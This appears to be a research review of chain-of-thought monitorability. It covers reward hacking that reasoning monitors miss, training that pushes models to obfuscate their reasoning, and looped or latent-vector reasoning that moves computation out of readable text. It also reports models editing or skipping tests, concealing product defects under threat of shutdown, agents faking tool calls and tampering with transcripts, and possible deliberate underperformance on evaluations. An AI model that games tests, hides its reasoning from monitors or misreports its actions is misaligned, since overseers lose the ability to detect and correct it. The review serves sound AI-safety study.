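Rewarding the reasoning text can make it less informative, but does not always do so. One way to predict the effect is to split the total reward into a part that depends only on the text and a part that depends only on the output. To earn the output reward, the model has to carry out some computation, such as planning a repair or a hack. The predicted effect depends on whether text that scores well can also describe that computation truthfully.

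If truthful text can't score well, the two rewards are *in conflict*, and the rule predicts a loss of monitorability. The penalty in the Baker experiment is an example, since an accurate description of a hack triggers the monitor. If truthful text can still score well, the rewards are *orthogonal*, and the rule predicts no effect. A reward for writing in capital letters would be orthogonal, because a model could describe its hack in capitals. The rewards are *aligned* if high-scoring text pushes the model towards computations that also improve the output, and the rule predicts that monitorability will stay the same or improve. A reward for sound steps in a mathematical argument can be aligned.

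Tests in two environments support the rule. In one, a model had to plant a backdoor in code while a monitor looked for reasoning about it. In the other, a model had to track a series of coin flips, and a length penalty pushed it towards abbreviations that a reader couldn't reliably interpret. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they didn't. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimise, apparently because models have a strong tendency to reason openly. This could explain why some earlier experiments with a penalty found no obfuscation.

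The rule is harder to apply to reward hacking than these examples suggest. If the tests are sound, only a real repair passes, and the penalty is harmless because the monitor doesn't flag an honest description of a repair. If the tests have a flaw, the penalty conflicts with the reward for exploiting it. To tell which case applies, a developer has to know whether the tests can be exploited, which the monitor was supposed to help find out.

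### Low monitorability without a penalty

The rule also assumes that the reasoning starts out transparent and that a reward on the text is what spoils it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested what happens when only the output earns a reward, but the reward is for the wrong thing. They trained two copies of each model, one with a reward that matched the instructions and one with a reward that contradicted them. They used three tasks:

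- **Length.** The instructions set a word limit, and the faulty reward paid for exceeding it.
- **Judging.** The instructions asked for a fair comparison of two responses that people had liked equally, one from a Gemini model and one from a Claude model. The faulty reward paid for favouring Gemini.
- **Coding.** The instructions asked for code that passes every test. The faulty reward paid for code that passed at least one of ten tests and failed at least one.

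The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the task and the reasoning but not the output. Each score below is an average over three training runs. The scores use the version of g-mean² for interventions, which accounts for hacks that would have happened without the intervention, in this case the faulty reward.

| Task | Model | Hack rate under faulty reward | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 0.31 |
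| Length | gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 0.23 |
| Length | Nemotron 3 Nano | 100% | 0.08 |
| Judging | gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 0.01 |
| Judging | gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 0.04 |
| Judging | Nemotron 3 Nano | 93% | 0.02 |
| Coding | gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 0.27 |
| Coding | gpt-oss-120b | 61% | 0.20 |
| Coding | Nemotron 3 Nano | 59% | 0.00 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the length task, the models reasoned mainly about staying within the limit, then wrote up to three times the limit. In the judging task, they seldom mentioned which company's model had written a response. The coding results varied so much between runs that the standard deviation for gpt-oss-20b was as large as its average score. In some runs, the reasoning included a draft of the program, which the monitor could check for errors. In others, it shrank to phrases such as "Output code." A stronger monitor helped only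 when the reasoning contained evidence of a hack. The average score was 0.13 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.04 with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

The contradiction between instructions and reward wasn't essential. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the average score on the length task fell only from 0.21 to 0.19. The score rose for gpt-oss-120b and fell for the other two models.

"Degrades" in the title slightly overstates the evidence, because the scores were low throughout training rather than falling from a high start. Unlike the exit(0) hack, writing long answers and favouring Gemini may be habits that reinforcement built without any plan, so the model may have had little intent to report. Counting words is enough to catch the hack in the first task, and tallying scores over many comparisons would expose the bias in the second. But a developer who had avoided grading the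 reasoning would still have received little warning from it.

Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to work out what the reward really favours and train the model to mention it. They give a language model a sample of outputs with their rewards and ask it for eight descriptions of the reward. They keep the one that most increases an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. They then restart training with the description in the prompt for half the attempts, but update the model as if the description hadn't been there, so that it learns to bring up the objective by itself. The share of hacks the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%, and average g-mean² rose from 0.13 to 0.37.

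The models still hacked at almost the same rate, 79% on average compared with 87% before, so the method makes hacks visible without preventing them. It also increased false alarms, especially in the judging task, where the monitor began to flag models that had learned the correct reward. The description may be more useful than the second training run. According to one coding description, the reward was "effectively inverted relative to the stated intent", and a developer who read that could fix the grader. Some descriptions of the correct coding reward were also wrong, though. According to them, it favoured familiar-looking solutions over valid unconventional ones, when it only checked whether the code passed the tests.

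### Reinforcement learning that makes reasoning easier to monitor

Some reinforcement learning increases monitorability instead. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models on mathematics, code, science and instruction-following, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. They measured monitorability mostly with hint-based intervention evaluations like OpenAI's. Training on all four kinds of data raised the monitorability score, g-mean², by 0.15 in the first 300 steps and by another 0.09 in the next 500. Training on mathematics alone raised it by 0.11 and then lowered it by 0.04.

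The gain depended on the training data, not on how capable the models became. Instruction-following data helped most. One model became slightly harder to monitor on science questions after training on science. Training on very hard mathematics problems produced much smaller gains than training on easy ones.

Xiong and colleagues also found that models with higher g-mean² scores attended more to the prompt and less to their own reasoning when writing the answer. This is a reason to be cautious about the measure, because the hints are in the prompt and a model could score well by following it even if its reasoning had little effect on its answer. A second test, which changed the conclusion of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed to match, agreed well with g-mean² for the larger model but less consistently for the smaller one. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally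 Important Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to ensure that the reasoning determines the answer or that a reader can verify it.

These results are compatible with Yan and Hewitt's. Reasoning about the prompt helps predict the output when the grader rewards what the prompt requests, but leaves out information needed to predict the output when the grader rewards something else. Reward hacking belongs to the second case, so a rise in monitorability on questions with a sound grader is weak evidence that a monitor will catch hacks.

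Developers can also train for monitorability directly. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that helps predict the output, without using a monitor at all. For one prompt x, the model produces n attempts, each with reasoning z and output o. The reward for an attempt is

(1/|o|) × [log π(o | x, z) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(o | x, zₖ))],

where |o| is the length of the output in tokens and π(o | x, z) is the probability that the model gives that output after that reasoning. The sum runs over the reasoning from all n attempts. This estimates the *mutual information* between reasoning and output, meaning how much the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already does.

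Suppose one of four attempts skips the tests. Given that attempt's reasoning, which states the plan, the model would skip the tests with probability 0.8. Given the reasoning from any of the other three, the probability would be 0.1. The average is 0.275, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If all four pieces of reasoning were vague and made skipping the tests equally likely, the reward would be log 1, which is 0.

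A model could also score well by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its outputs. To discourage this, the researchers add a constraint that keeps the model's output after a given piece of reasoning close to what it would have been before this training. They had found in an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but doesn't guarantee that a monitor can extract it.

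The researchers tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained against a monitor that read only its reasoning. Out of three training runs, they chose the one that hacked most. They counted code as a hack if it passed the tests the model could see but failed the full set, so the count may include some honest mistakes.

| Model | Hacking rate | Correct solutions | Recall | False-positive rate |
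|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training against the monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After information reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After information reward with constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the constraint, false alarms stayed rare and the model solved far more problems, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks. Most of the improvement came from a change in behaviour, as the retrained model's reasoning mostly led to correct code rather than just disclosing the old hacks. When the researchers gave this reasoning to the original model, it solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12.0% using its own.

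The method also helped with a larger model that had learned to conceal product defects from customers. This model had been trained on documents that described a monitor and threatened shutdown if the monitor detected concealment, with no penalty on its reasoning. The method raised the monitor's recall on the model's remaining deceptions from 39.5% to 93.1%. Both models were deliberately made to obfuscate, though, and Anwar and colleagues haven't shown that the method works on obfuscation that arises naturally in stronger agents.

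Developers can also use a monitor's verdict in the reward more safely, by rewarding the model for disclosing an influence rather than for avoiding a flag. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests such a reward alongside two other training methods, on pairs of prompts with and without a planted influence. Monitorability generally improved, though the amount varied with the method, the model and the monitor. But this approach needs examples where the developer already knows what the model should disclose, which isn't possible for hacks that nobody has discovered.

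### Hidden intent and reasoning that was never written

Before the repair, the Qwen model made 768 attempts at the test problems, and the monitor cleared 756 of them. Of the cleared attempts, 654 (86.5%) were hacks. That is slightly more than the 86.3% among all attempts, so the overseer learned nothing useful from a clean verdict. The same danger exists for a model that reasons in its activations, because if its plans don't reach the text, a transcript without suspicious passages isn't evidence of a run without hacks.

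But these experiments don't show what a model that reasons without text could do. The obfuscated hacks, such as editing a test, were simple enough that they may never have needed written reasoning. A model that can carry out many more steps internally might manage hacks that a text-reasoning model would have to write out. On the other hand, it may never have been penalised for revealing its intent, so its hacks could be easier to detect from its actions, and perhaps its activations, than those of a model that training had pushed towards concealment.

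A model could also stop writing out its plans even if its reasoning text is never penalised. Baker and colleagues note that developers can already train a model to get some of the benefits of a chain of thought without writing one.

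## How reasoning can move out of text

A model's reasoning can leave the text in three ways. The model can do more work in each pass through its layers, run some of the layers several times before it writes a token, or feed itself a vector where it would normally feed back a token. An overseer can still read something in each case, but the amount of computation between readable tokens varies widely.

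### More work in a single pass

In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its own contribution to the vectors it receives from the layer below. If H₀ stands for the vectors of the input tokens, the rule is

Hₗ = Hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(Hₗ₋₁), for l = 1, 2, ..., L,

where Fₗ is the calculation in layer l and L is the number of layers. An overseer gets one readable token for every L layers.

A model can do more reasoning in one forward pass if it has more layers or if training teaches it to use its layers better. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) describes a method that trains a model to carry out several steps of its chain of thought in one pass. The architecture stays the same and every token is still readable, but the model writes fewer tokens.

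Adding layers has been a slow way to move reasoning out of text. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research found that the depth of open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters they use for each token. Combined with the historical growth in training compute, this implies that depth grows by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

### Looping a block of layers

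A *looped transformer* applies the same block of layers several times before it emits a token. The best-known example is Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained on about 800 billion tokens. It has three parts: two opening layers P, a block R of four layers that the model repeats, and two closing layers C. For input x and r loops, the rule is

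e = P(x),

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, 2, ..., r,

next-token probabilities = C(sᵣ).

The starting state s₀ is random noise. Each loop combines the previous loop's state with e, the processed input, so the block always has access to the text it is working on. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops during training, with an average of 32, so that a user could choose the number later.

Huginn stores only eight layers, but with r loops it runs 2 + 4r + 2 layers in sequence for each token. That is 132 layers at 32 loops and 260 at 64.

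Running more loops improves Huginn's accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, it solved almost none of the problems with one loop and between 35% and 42% with 32 loops, depending on how strictly the scoring program looked for the answer. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, it nearly reached its best score with eight loops.

Huginn still writes a token after each set of loops, and it can write a chain of thought, as it did in the test that produced the GSM8K scores. An overseer can therefore read as many tokens as before, but the model does more hidden computation before each one. The amount of computation can also vary from token to token. In one experiment, the researchers stopped looping once two successive loops gave nearly the same next-token probabilities. The model took about 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school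 mathematics. An overseer could log the number of loops, which would show where the model did more computation but not what it computed.

### Feeding back a vector in place of a token

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed the token itself. They call their method Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Normally, a model turns its last layer's output into a token, and the next pass starts from that token's *embedding*, the fixed vector that represents it. A Coconut model has a second mode in which it skips the token. If hₜ is the last layer's output at position t and e(xₜ₊₁) is the embedding of the next token, then

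next input = e(xₜ₊₁) when the model is writing text,

next input = hₜ when it is reasoning in vectors.

Each vector fed back in this way is a *continuous thought*. One special marker switches the model into this mode and another switches it back. Hao and colleagues fixed the number of continuous thoughts in advance in most experiments, but training a small classifier to decide when to stop worked about as well.

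Training starts from examples with a written chain of thought. In the next stage, the researchers replace the first written step with one or more continuous thoughts. In the stage after that, they replace the first two steps, and so on. They score the model only on the remaining text, so a continuous thought has to help the model predict that text but doesn't have to mean the same as the step it replaced.

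Training can also adjust continuous thoughts more directly than tokens. A continuous thought is a list of numbers, so the training algorithm can calculate how a tiny change to it would affect later passes, which it can't do for the discrete choice of a token. The algorithm can then adjust the earlier pass to make the thought more useful to the later ones. Sheffield and colleagues think this is an especially likely way for a representation to become hard to monitor, because nothing in the adjustments keeps it close to human language.

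Hao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small, old model, using logic puzzles that require finding a path through a network of facts. The version trained to write its reasoning often invented links or ended up at the wrong target. Accuracy improved as continuous thoughts replaced more of the written steps. The researchers think this is because one continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model can postpone choosing between them.

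An overseer of such a model can read the question and whatever the model writes once it returns to text, but not the reasoning in between. If continuous thoughts have replaced every reasoning step, the overseer can read only the question and the answer. In the BuildTool case, the agent could have worked out how to skip the tests before writing any readable text, although the patch would still have been visible.

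### Counting the hidden steps

*Hidden serial depth*, which most researchers call "opaque serial depth", is the longest chain of computing steps a model can take without passing through readable text. Multiplications that a layer does in parallel don't add to the depth.

The simplest way to measure depth between readable tokens is to count layers. An ordinary transformer with L layers has a depth of L, because each pass ends in a readable token. Looping the whole network r times increases the depth to r × L. If the model produces n continuous thoughts between readable tokens, the depth is (n + 1) × L, because the model needs one more pass to produce the next piece of text.

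| Design | Layers in sequence without readable text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model with 60 layers | 60 |
| The same 60 layers, looped twice | 120 |
| Huginn, 32 loops | 132 |
| Huginn, 64 loops | 260 |
| GPT-2 (12 layers) with 6 continuous thoughts | 84 |
| 60-layer model with 1,000 continuous thoughts | 60,060 |

The 60-layer models are hypothetical and included for comparison. The Coconut model that Hao and colleagues tested was shallower than Huginn, but its depth grows with the length of the reasoning. Modern models often reason for thousands of tokens, and a model that replaced all those tokens with continuous thoughts would have a hidden depth hundreds of times greater than any looped model in the table.

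Layers are an imprecise unit because designers can put very different amounts of work into one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore break the network into elementary operations, each of which takes at most two numbers, and count the longest sequence of them. Most of the depth comes from adding up long lists. Adding 4,096 numbers in pairs takes 12 rounds, since each round halves the list. Sheffield and colleagues use a slightly different set of elementary operations and give an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

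depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where d is the length of the vectors, S is the number of tokens in the input, and the brackets mean rounding up. Huginn's vectors have 5,280 numbers, and its training texts were 4,096 tokens long, so each layer counts for 4 × 13 + 12 + 17 = 81 operations. By this rough estimate, Huginn has a depth of about 10,700 at 32 loops and 21,000 at 64. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. A small research model can therefore match or exceed the depth of far larger ones just by looping.

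Depth figures from different papers aren't interchangeable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate by hand an upper limit of 4,490 operations for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, while Sheffield and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 1,954. The limits differ because a single operation under Sheffield and colleagues' counting rules can do more than a single operation under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules. Sheffield and colleagues recommend giving the depth of a model whose design is secret as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth, with the same counting rules for both.

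The count can also mislead about a single model. It makes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, look unusually deep because each layer repeats a small normalising calculation many times. These repetitions add about 12,200 operations, but they act on only 16 numbers at a time and contain nothing that training could have shaped, so they can't contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their measure.

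### What counts as readable

Any figure for hidden depth depends on which intermediate steps count as readable by a person. Sheffield and colleagues count a step as readable if the model originally learned to produce it by imitating human text or other human media, it uses only symbols that got their meaning that way, and developers haven't changed the model to treat those symbols as some other kind of data. They chose these conditions so that developers can apply them before training starts. As a result, a chain of thought still counts as readable even if it turns into gibberish during reinforcement learning or a penalty makes it uninformative, so low hidden depth doesn't show that a reasoning monitor will work.

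A model's measured depth can depend heavily on whether its intermediate steps count as readable. DiffusionGemma, which Google released in 2026, produces a stretch of text by refining all of it at once over many steps, passing some hidden vectors between steps along with the draft. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's depth at up to 608,016 operations over 48 steps, 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. The ratio drops to 1.1 if the intermediate steps count as readable.

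Researchers at Google DeepMind argue that they can often work out what the hidden vectors represent. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that such methods can fully replace a written chain of thought, and expect the methods to become less effective as models grow. An overseer told that a model's depth is "only slightly higher" should therefore ask which steps the developer counted as readable and how anyone checked that they were.

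### When hidden results carry over between tokens

A model can have a very large hidden depth even if it writes a normal-looking token after every pass. This happens if a result computed at a late stage of one token reaches an early stage of the next without going through the text.

Transformers keep a *cache* of vectors from earlier tokens so that they don't have to recompute them. In an ordinary model, each layer reads only what the same layer stored, so a hidden result can move to a later token but never to an earlier layer. A looped model can preserve this limit by keeping a separate cache for each loop. But separate caches use a lot of memory, so Geiping and colleagues also tried sharing storage between loops. In one test, they gave Huginn only four cache slots per token, with later loops overwriting earlier ones, and its score on a conversation benchmark didn't fall.

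Sheffield and colleagues point out that sharing makes the hidden depth grow with the number of tokens. Suppose 32 loops per token share four storage places. By the end of a token, loop 29 has overwritten what loop 1 stored, so loop 1 of the next token reads the result of the earlier token's first 28 loops, which contain 112 layers. This can happen at every token, so while the model writes 1,000 readable tokens, the hidden chain could grow to more than 100,000 layers.

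This is an upper limit on what the design allows. Huginn wasn't trained with a shared cache, and the experiment doesn't show that Huginn used the path for reasoning. Developers may also have a reason to avoid sharing the cache. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a looped model released in July 2026, performed worse with a shared cache in its developers' tests.

The *full-bandwidth transformer*, from an August 2026 paper, creates such a path on purpose. After writing each token, it blends the last layer's output with that token's embedding and uses the result as the next input. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, a model with 1 billion parameters wrote shorter reasoning on a maths benchmark without losing accuracy, but the shortening disappeared after further training to follow instructions. An overseer could read every token from such a model without knowing how much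 of the reasoning had bypassed the text.

Agents could also keep hidden vectors in a long-term memory or send them to each other. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, with such a memory, the number of layers and tokens no longer limits the hidden depth, because each session can build on vectors saved in earlier ones.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

The Information attributed Astra's extra computing between tokens to a looped design. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an online post that reviews the evidence, The Information also reported that the approach resembles that of Geiping and colleagues and that OpenAI is limiting its use to keep the chain of thought legible.

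OpenAI hasn't confirmed that Astra loops. Pachocki said the depth of Astra's "computation graph" is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but Raschka notes that this would also be true of a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers. Raschka still thinks a looped design is highly likely.

If the statement is accurate, it rules out anything like a thousand continuous thoughts in a row, but it gives less information about smaller changes. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, so outsiders can't turn the ratio into a depth. GPT-4 also dates from 2023 and isn't Astra's immediate predecessor. Sheffield and colleagues think the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. That would be several years' growth at the usual rate.

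Other missing details matter just as much to an overseer:

- how many loops Astra uses, if any, and whether OpenAI trained it with more than it now runs
- whether someone could raise the number later without much retraining
- whether hidden results carry over between tokens, and whether Pachocki's figure would include them if they did

Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, an article for Fortune, that Pachocki has promised more details about Astra's architecture. Kahn overstates the effect of looping by writing that the final answer is the only text a looped model produces. Huginn is a looped model, and it writes ordinary tokens and can reason in them.

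### Is looping different from adding layers?

Raschka argues that looping is a small change. Nanbeige4.2-3B sends its vectors through the same 22 layers twice, which takes about as much computation as 44 separate layers but less memory for the weights. With either looped or separate layers, the extra computation happens in hidden vectors before the next token. Raschka accepts that a model with more loops may write out less of its reasoning, but says the same is true of a bigger model. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's smaller model, uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and that few people worry that Sol is much less interpretable because it uses fewer tokens.

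The argument is sound for two models of equal depth. It's hard to see why 32 layers run twice should hide more reasoning than 64 layers run once, and *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests they might be slightly easier to monitor, because repeating the same weights limits what the network can compute. But the comparison with Sol doesn't show that looping is harmless. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons at length is easier to monitor than a larger one that performs as well with less reasoning. If looping is just another way to make a model bigger, it should also make the model harder to monitor.

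Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who helped write the Redwood paper on hidden depth, worries about what happens after release. He says Pachocki's statement is consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI has set low and could easily turn up. He asks whether someone could get better performance by deploying Astra at much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training. He also asks whether Astra's ability to reason without text has jumped ahead of the trend, and whether the design makes it natural to add far more depth in the next training run.

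Adding layers to an ordinary model means training a new model or heavily modifying the old one, but Huginn's developers could go from 132 layers to 260 by changing a single setting, and the model still worked. Evidence about depth would therefore apply only to the setting the developer tested, and an overseer would need to know both the setting in use and the highest setting that works well.

Some critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications.

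### Does deep looping pay?

A developer will turn the dial up only if the gains are worth the cost. Published models give some indication.

| Model | Layers stored | Loops | Layers run per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 3.5 billion parameters | 8 | 32 | 132 |
| Ouro-Thinking, 2.6 billion | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2, 3 billion | 22 | 2 | 44 |

Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, also uses two loops, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*. That figure comes from a literature summary that an AI model wrote for the post, whose author hadn't read most of the papers. On these numbers, developers have moved towards fewer loops as they have built larger models. But a model with fewer loops can still be deeper. Ouro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, runs only four loops but is deeper than Huginn because it repeats a much larger block.

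Looping makes a model slower and increases its memory use. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), each extra loop adds the delay of another full pass through the block, and the usual cache grows in proportion to the number of loops. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. Two passes seem worthwhile, however. SMELT, a September 2026 study with models of up to 54 billion parameters, ran the middle half of the layers twice and made the network narrower to keep compute per token the same. Raschka reports the study's estimate that this design needs 7% to 18% less training compute to reach the same quality.

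Running a model for more loops also hasn't replaced written reasoning so far. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested Huginn on GSM8K with instructions not to write out its reasoning, and increased the number of loops. The model still did much worse than when it wrote out its steps, and an attempt to decode the loops found little sign of step-by-step reasoning.

This evidence suggests that a rapid move to hundreds of loops is unlikely, but it comes from models much smaller than Astra, and the number of useful loops depends on the task. On a set of difficult science questions, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when given only the question, and after about 32 when also given 25 to 50 worked examples. Coding agents process far more material than that, so they might benefit from more loops than the usual benchmarks suggest.

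Designs other than looping are also worth watching. Google has already released DiffusionGemma, and if we count its hidden vectors as unreadable, its increase in depth is greater than two or four loops would give.

### How much hidden depth is too much?

Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, proposed that AIs still rely mainly on text as long as every chain of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through words or pieces of words. He estimated that one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations, so a model of that depth could loop about 250 times without producing text before exceeding the limit.

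The threshold is hard to use without Roger's counting rule. His figure for GPT-3, which has 96 layers, works out to about four operations per layer. At that rate, Huginn at 64 loops has roughly 1,100 operations, and the 60-layer model would need about 400 continuous thoughts to cross the threshold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count more finely and give an ordinary model, Gemma 3 27B, up to 11,662 operations, so nine loops through a model like that would cross it. DiffusionGemma's count of 608,016 is six times the threshold, but Roger's rule would give it fewer than 20,000 even if each of its 48 steps were as deep as a pass through GPT-3.

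Geoffrey Irving, who also works on AI safety, objects to thresholds this high under any counting rule. He has asked specialists in circuit complexity, which studies what networks of limited depth can calculate. So far they agree that limiting depth doesn't help much unless the limit is very low. Irving calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". He probably means hundreds of layers, in which case Huginn is already in that range and the largest ordinary models are close to it.

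The theory behind hidden depth is consistent with his view. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite planning as a problem that shallow networks probably can't solve in general, but the result concerns problems that grow without limit, so an overseer can't use it to determine whether 100 layers are enough to plan a particular hack on a particular grader.

Simple hacks, such as skipping a test, would be possible under any limit, however low. Extra depth matters more for hacks that take many dependent steps to work out, such as finding a flaw in an unfamiliar grader and disguising the exploit as a fix.

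An agent might need to do only part of its planning in its activations. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without human direction. According to Greenblatt, these agents were very interested in tampering with their transcripts, and they faked tool calls, the records of commands they had supposedly run. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that an agent would need only enough hidden reasoning to come up with such a trick, which could then let it do the rest unmonitored. The post's guess is that twice GPT-4's depth isn't enough for a robust version of this, but that 10 or 20 times might be.

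Nobody has tested that guess directly. A developer can calculate hidden depth before training, so it is useful for comparing designs, but it measures only how much room a model has to reason without writing. To find out what the model can do with that room, a developer has to give it problems and not let it write down any steps.

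## Measuring how much a model can work out without writing it down

Such a test matters to an overseer because of the *necessity argument*, which Scott Emmons of Google DeepMind and colleagues made in July 2025. If a plan is too hard for a model to work out without writing, a model that carries it out must have written at least part of it, and a monitor can read that part. *No-CoT capability* is what a model can solve when it must answer without writing any reasoning. Hidden serial depth sets an upper limit on this capability.

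The argument doesn't cover easier plans, which a model may or may not write out. This is consistent with METR's experiment with clues, in which models almost always revealed their use of clues that were too hard to use without written steps, but often didn't mention using easy ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports similar evidence from a much newer model, Astra, which doesn't seem able to hide reasoning that a task requires inside unrelated text. OpenAI concludes that the risk of Astra evading a monitor may be largely limited to tasks it can do without a chain of thought. This is less reassuring the more such tasks there are, and their number grows as models get better at working without a chain of thought.

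Another limitation of the argument is that it implies only that some of the working will be in the text, not that the model will state its purpose. An agent looking for a weakness in a grader might write several paragraphs about how the grader loads its files, and all of them could pass for debugging.

### How much thought a hack needs

Some hacks take almost no reasoning. Suppose a test checks that a function returns 42 when given 7. An agent that has opened the test file can add a line that returns 42 for that input, which only requires copying the number from the test. Skipping the tests is about as easy for a model that knows the testing program.

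Other hacks take several steps that depend on each other. The agent that copied a compiled reference solution had to find the file, identify what it contained, decompile it and fit the code into the repository. A model is much less likely to be able to plan all of this in a single pass.

But counting steps can exaggerate how much reasoning an agent has to write down. An agent sees the result of each command before it chooses the next, so a ten-step exploit might consist of ten easy decisions. An agent most needs written reasoning when it has to work out a lot between two actions, for example when it must predict how an unfamiliar grader will respond to a change it can try only once. An agent that explores through commands at least leaves a record of them for an action monitor.

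Training can also make a hack easier. An agent may need a lot of exploration and written reasoning to find a flaw the first time. After training has rewarded the exploit many times, the agent may use it without deliberation. A reasoning monitor therefore has the best chance of catching a difficult hack while it is still new to the agent.

A developer could test the difficulty of known hacks directly by giving the model tasks with planted flaws, turning off its written reasoning, and counting how often it exploits each flaw. If it succeeds, the hack doesn't require written reasoning. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that is able to exploit a flaw may still not do so.

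### How researchers measure no-CoT capability

Researchers usually measure general problem-solving ability. They choose problems with short answers that a program can check, turn off the model's reasoning and require an immediate answer. Without that last requirement, the model might work through the problem elsewhere, such as in code comments or a long explanation before the answer. OpenAI reports that Astra can do far more without a chain of thought than earlier models, including on tasks where it can't move its reasoning into tool calls or the final output.

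To compare models, researchers can express the difficulty of a problem as the time a person would need to solve it. A *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes at some chosen rate, usually half the time. If a model without written reasoning solved 90% of two-minute problems, 50% of eight-minute problems and 10% of half-hour problems, its no-CoT time horizon would be eight minutes. (These numbers are invented.)

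The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models before their release, has measured how far this ability has grown. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, the model Astra solved, without writing any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about 6 minutes.

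Astra's figure is nearly seven times the earlier maximum. OpenAI's system card, published three months before AISI's report, cites AISI evaluations as suggesting a roughly tenfold increase. Both figures are estimates, so the difference between them isn't important, and either would be a very large increase.

Forty minutes of a student's time doesn't correspond to a particular amount of computation. The student spends some of it writing, checking and trying approaches that fail, while a network can do many calculations in parallel. A model may also know a shortcut or have seen a similar problem during training. A 40-minute horizon in mathematics also doesn't mean that Astra could plan a hack that would take a programmer 40 minutes without writing out its reasoning. Finding a flaw in a repository involves reading a lot of unfamiliar code, and a model could be much better or worse at doing that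 without a chain of thought than it is at mathematics.

The score can also be too low if the model doesn't try its best. According to 凤凰网科技, in one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of its runs whether it was being evaluated. Researchers could discover this because the model wrote it down. With reasoning turned off, they would have no such text to check and would find it harder to tell whether a model can't do a task or is deliberately underperforming.

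OpenAI doesn't currently plan to let customers turn off Astra's reasoning entirely. The test is still relevant to ordinary use, because a model with reasoning turned on can write very little of its reasoning down, and Astra sometimes writes none.

### What makes no-CoT capability grow

In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* examined four possible influences on monitorability: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data generated by other models. Its two indirect measures, or *proxies*, were no-CoT capability and *controllability*, which is a model's ability to shape its reasoning text when instructed to.

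The researchers found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve no-CoT capability. They measured the quality of pretraining by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

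One likely reason for the connection is that people often write answers without showing the steps. If a document contains "17 × 23 = 391", a model can reliably predict "391" only by doing the multiplication internally or having memorized the result. Learning to predict such text therefore gives a model practice at reaching answers without writing out the steps.

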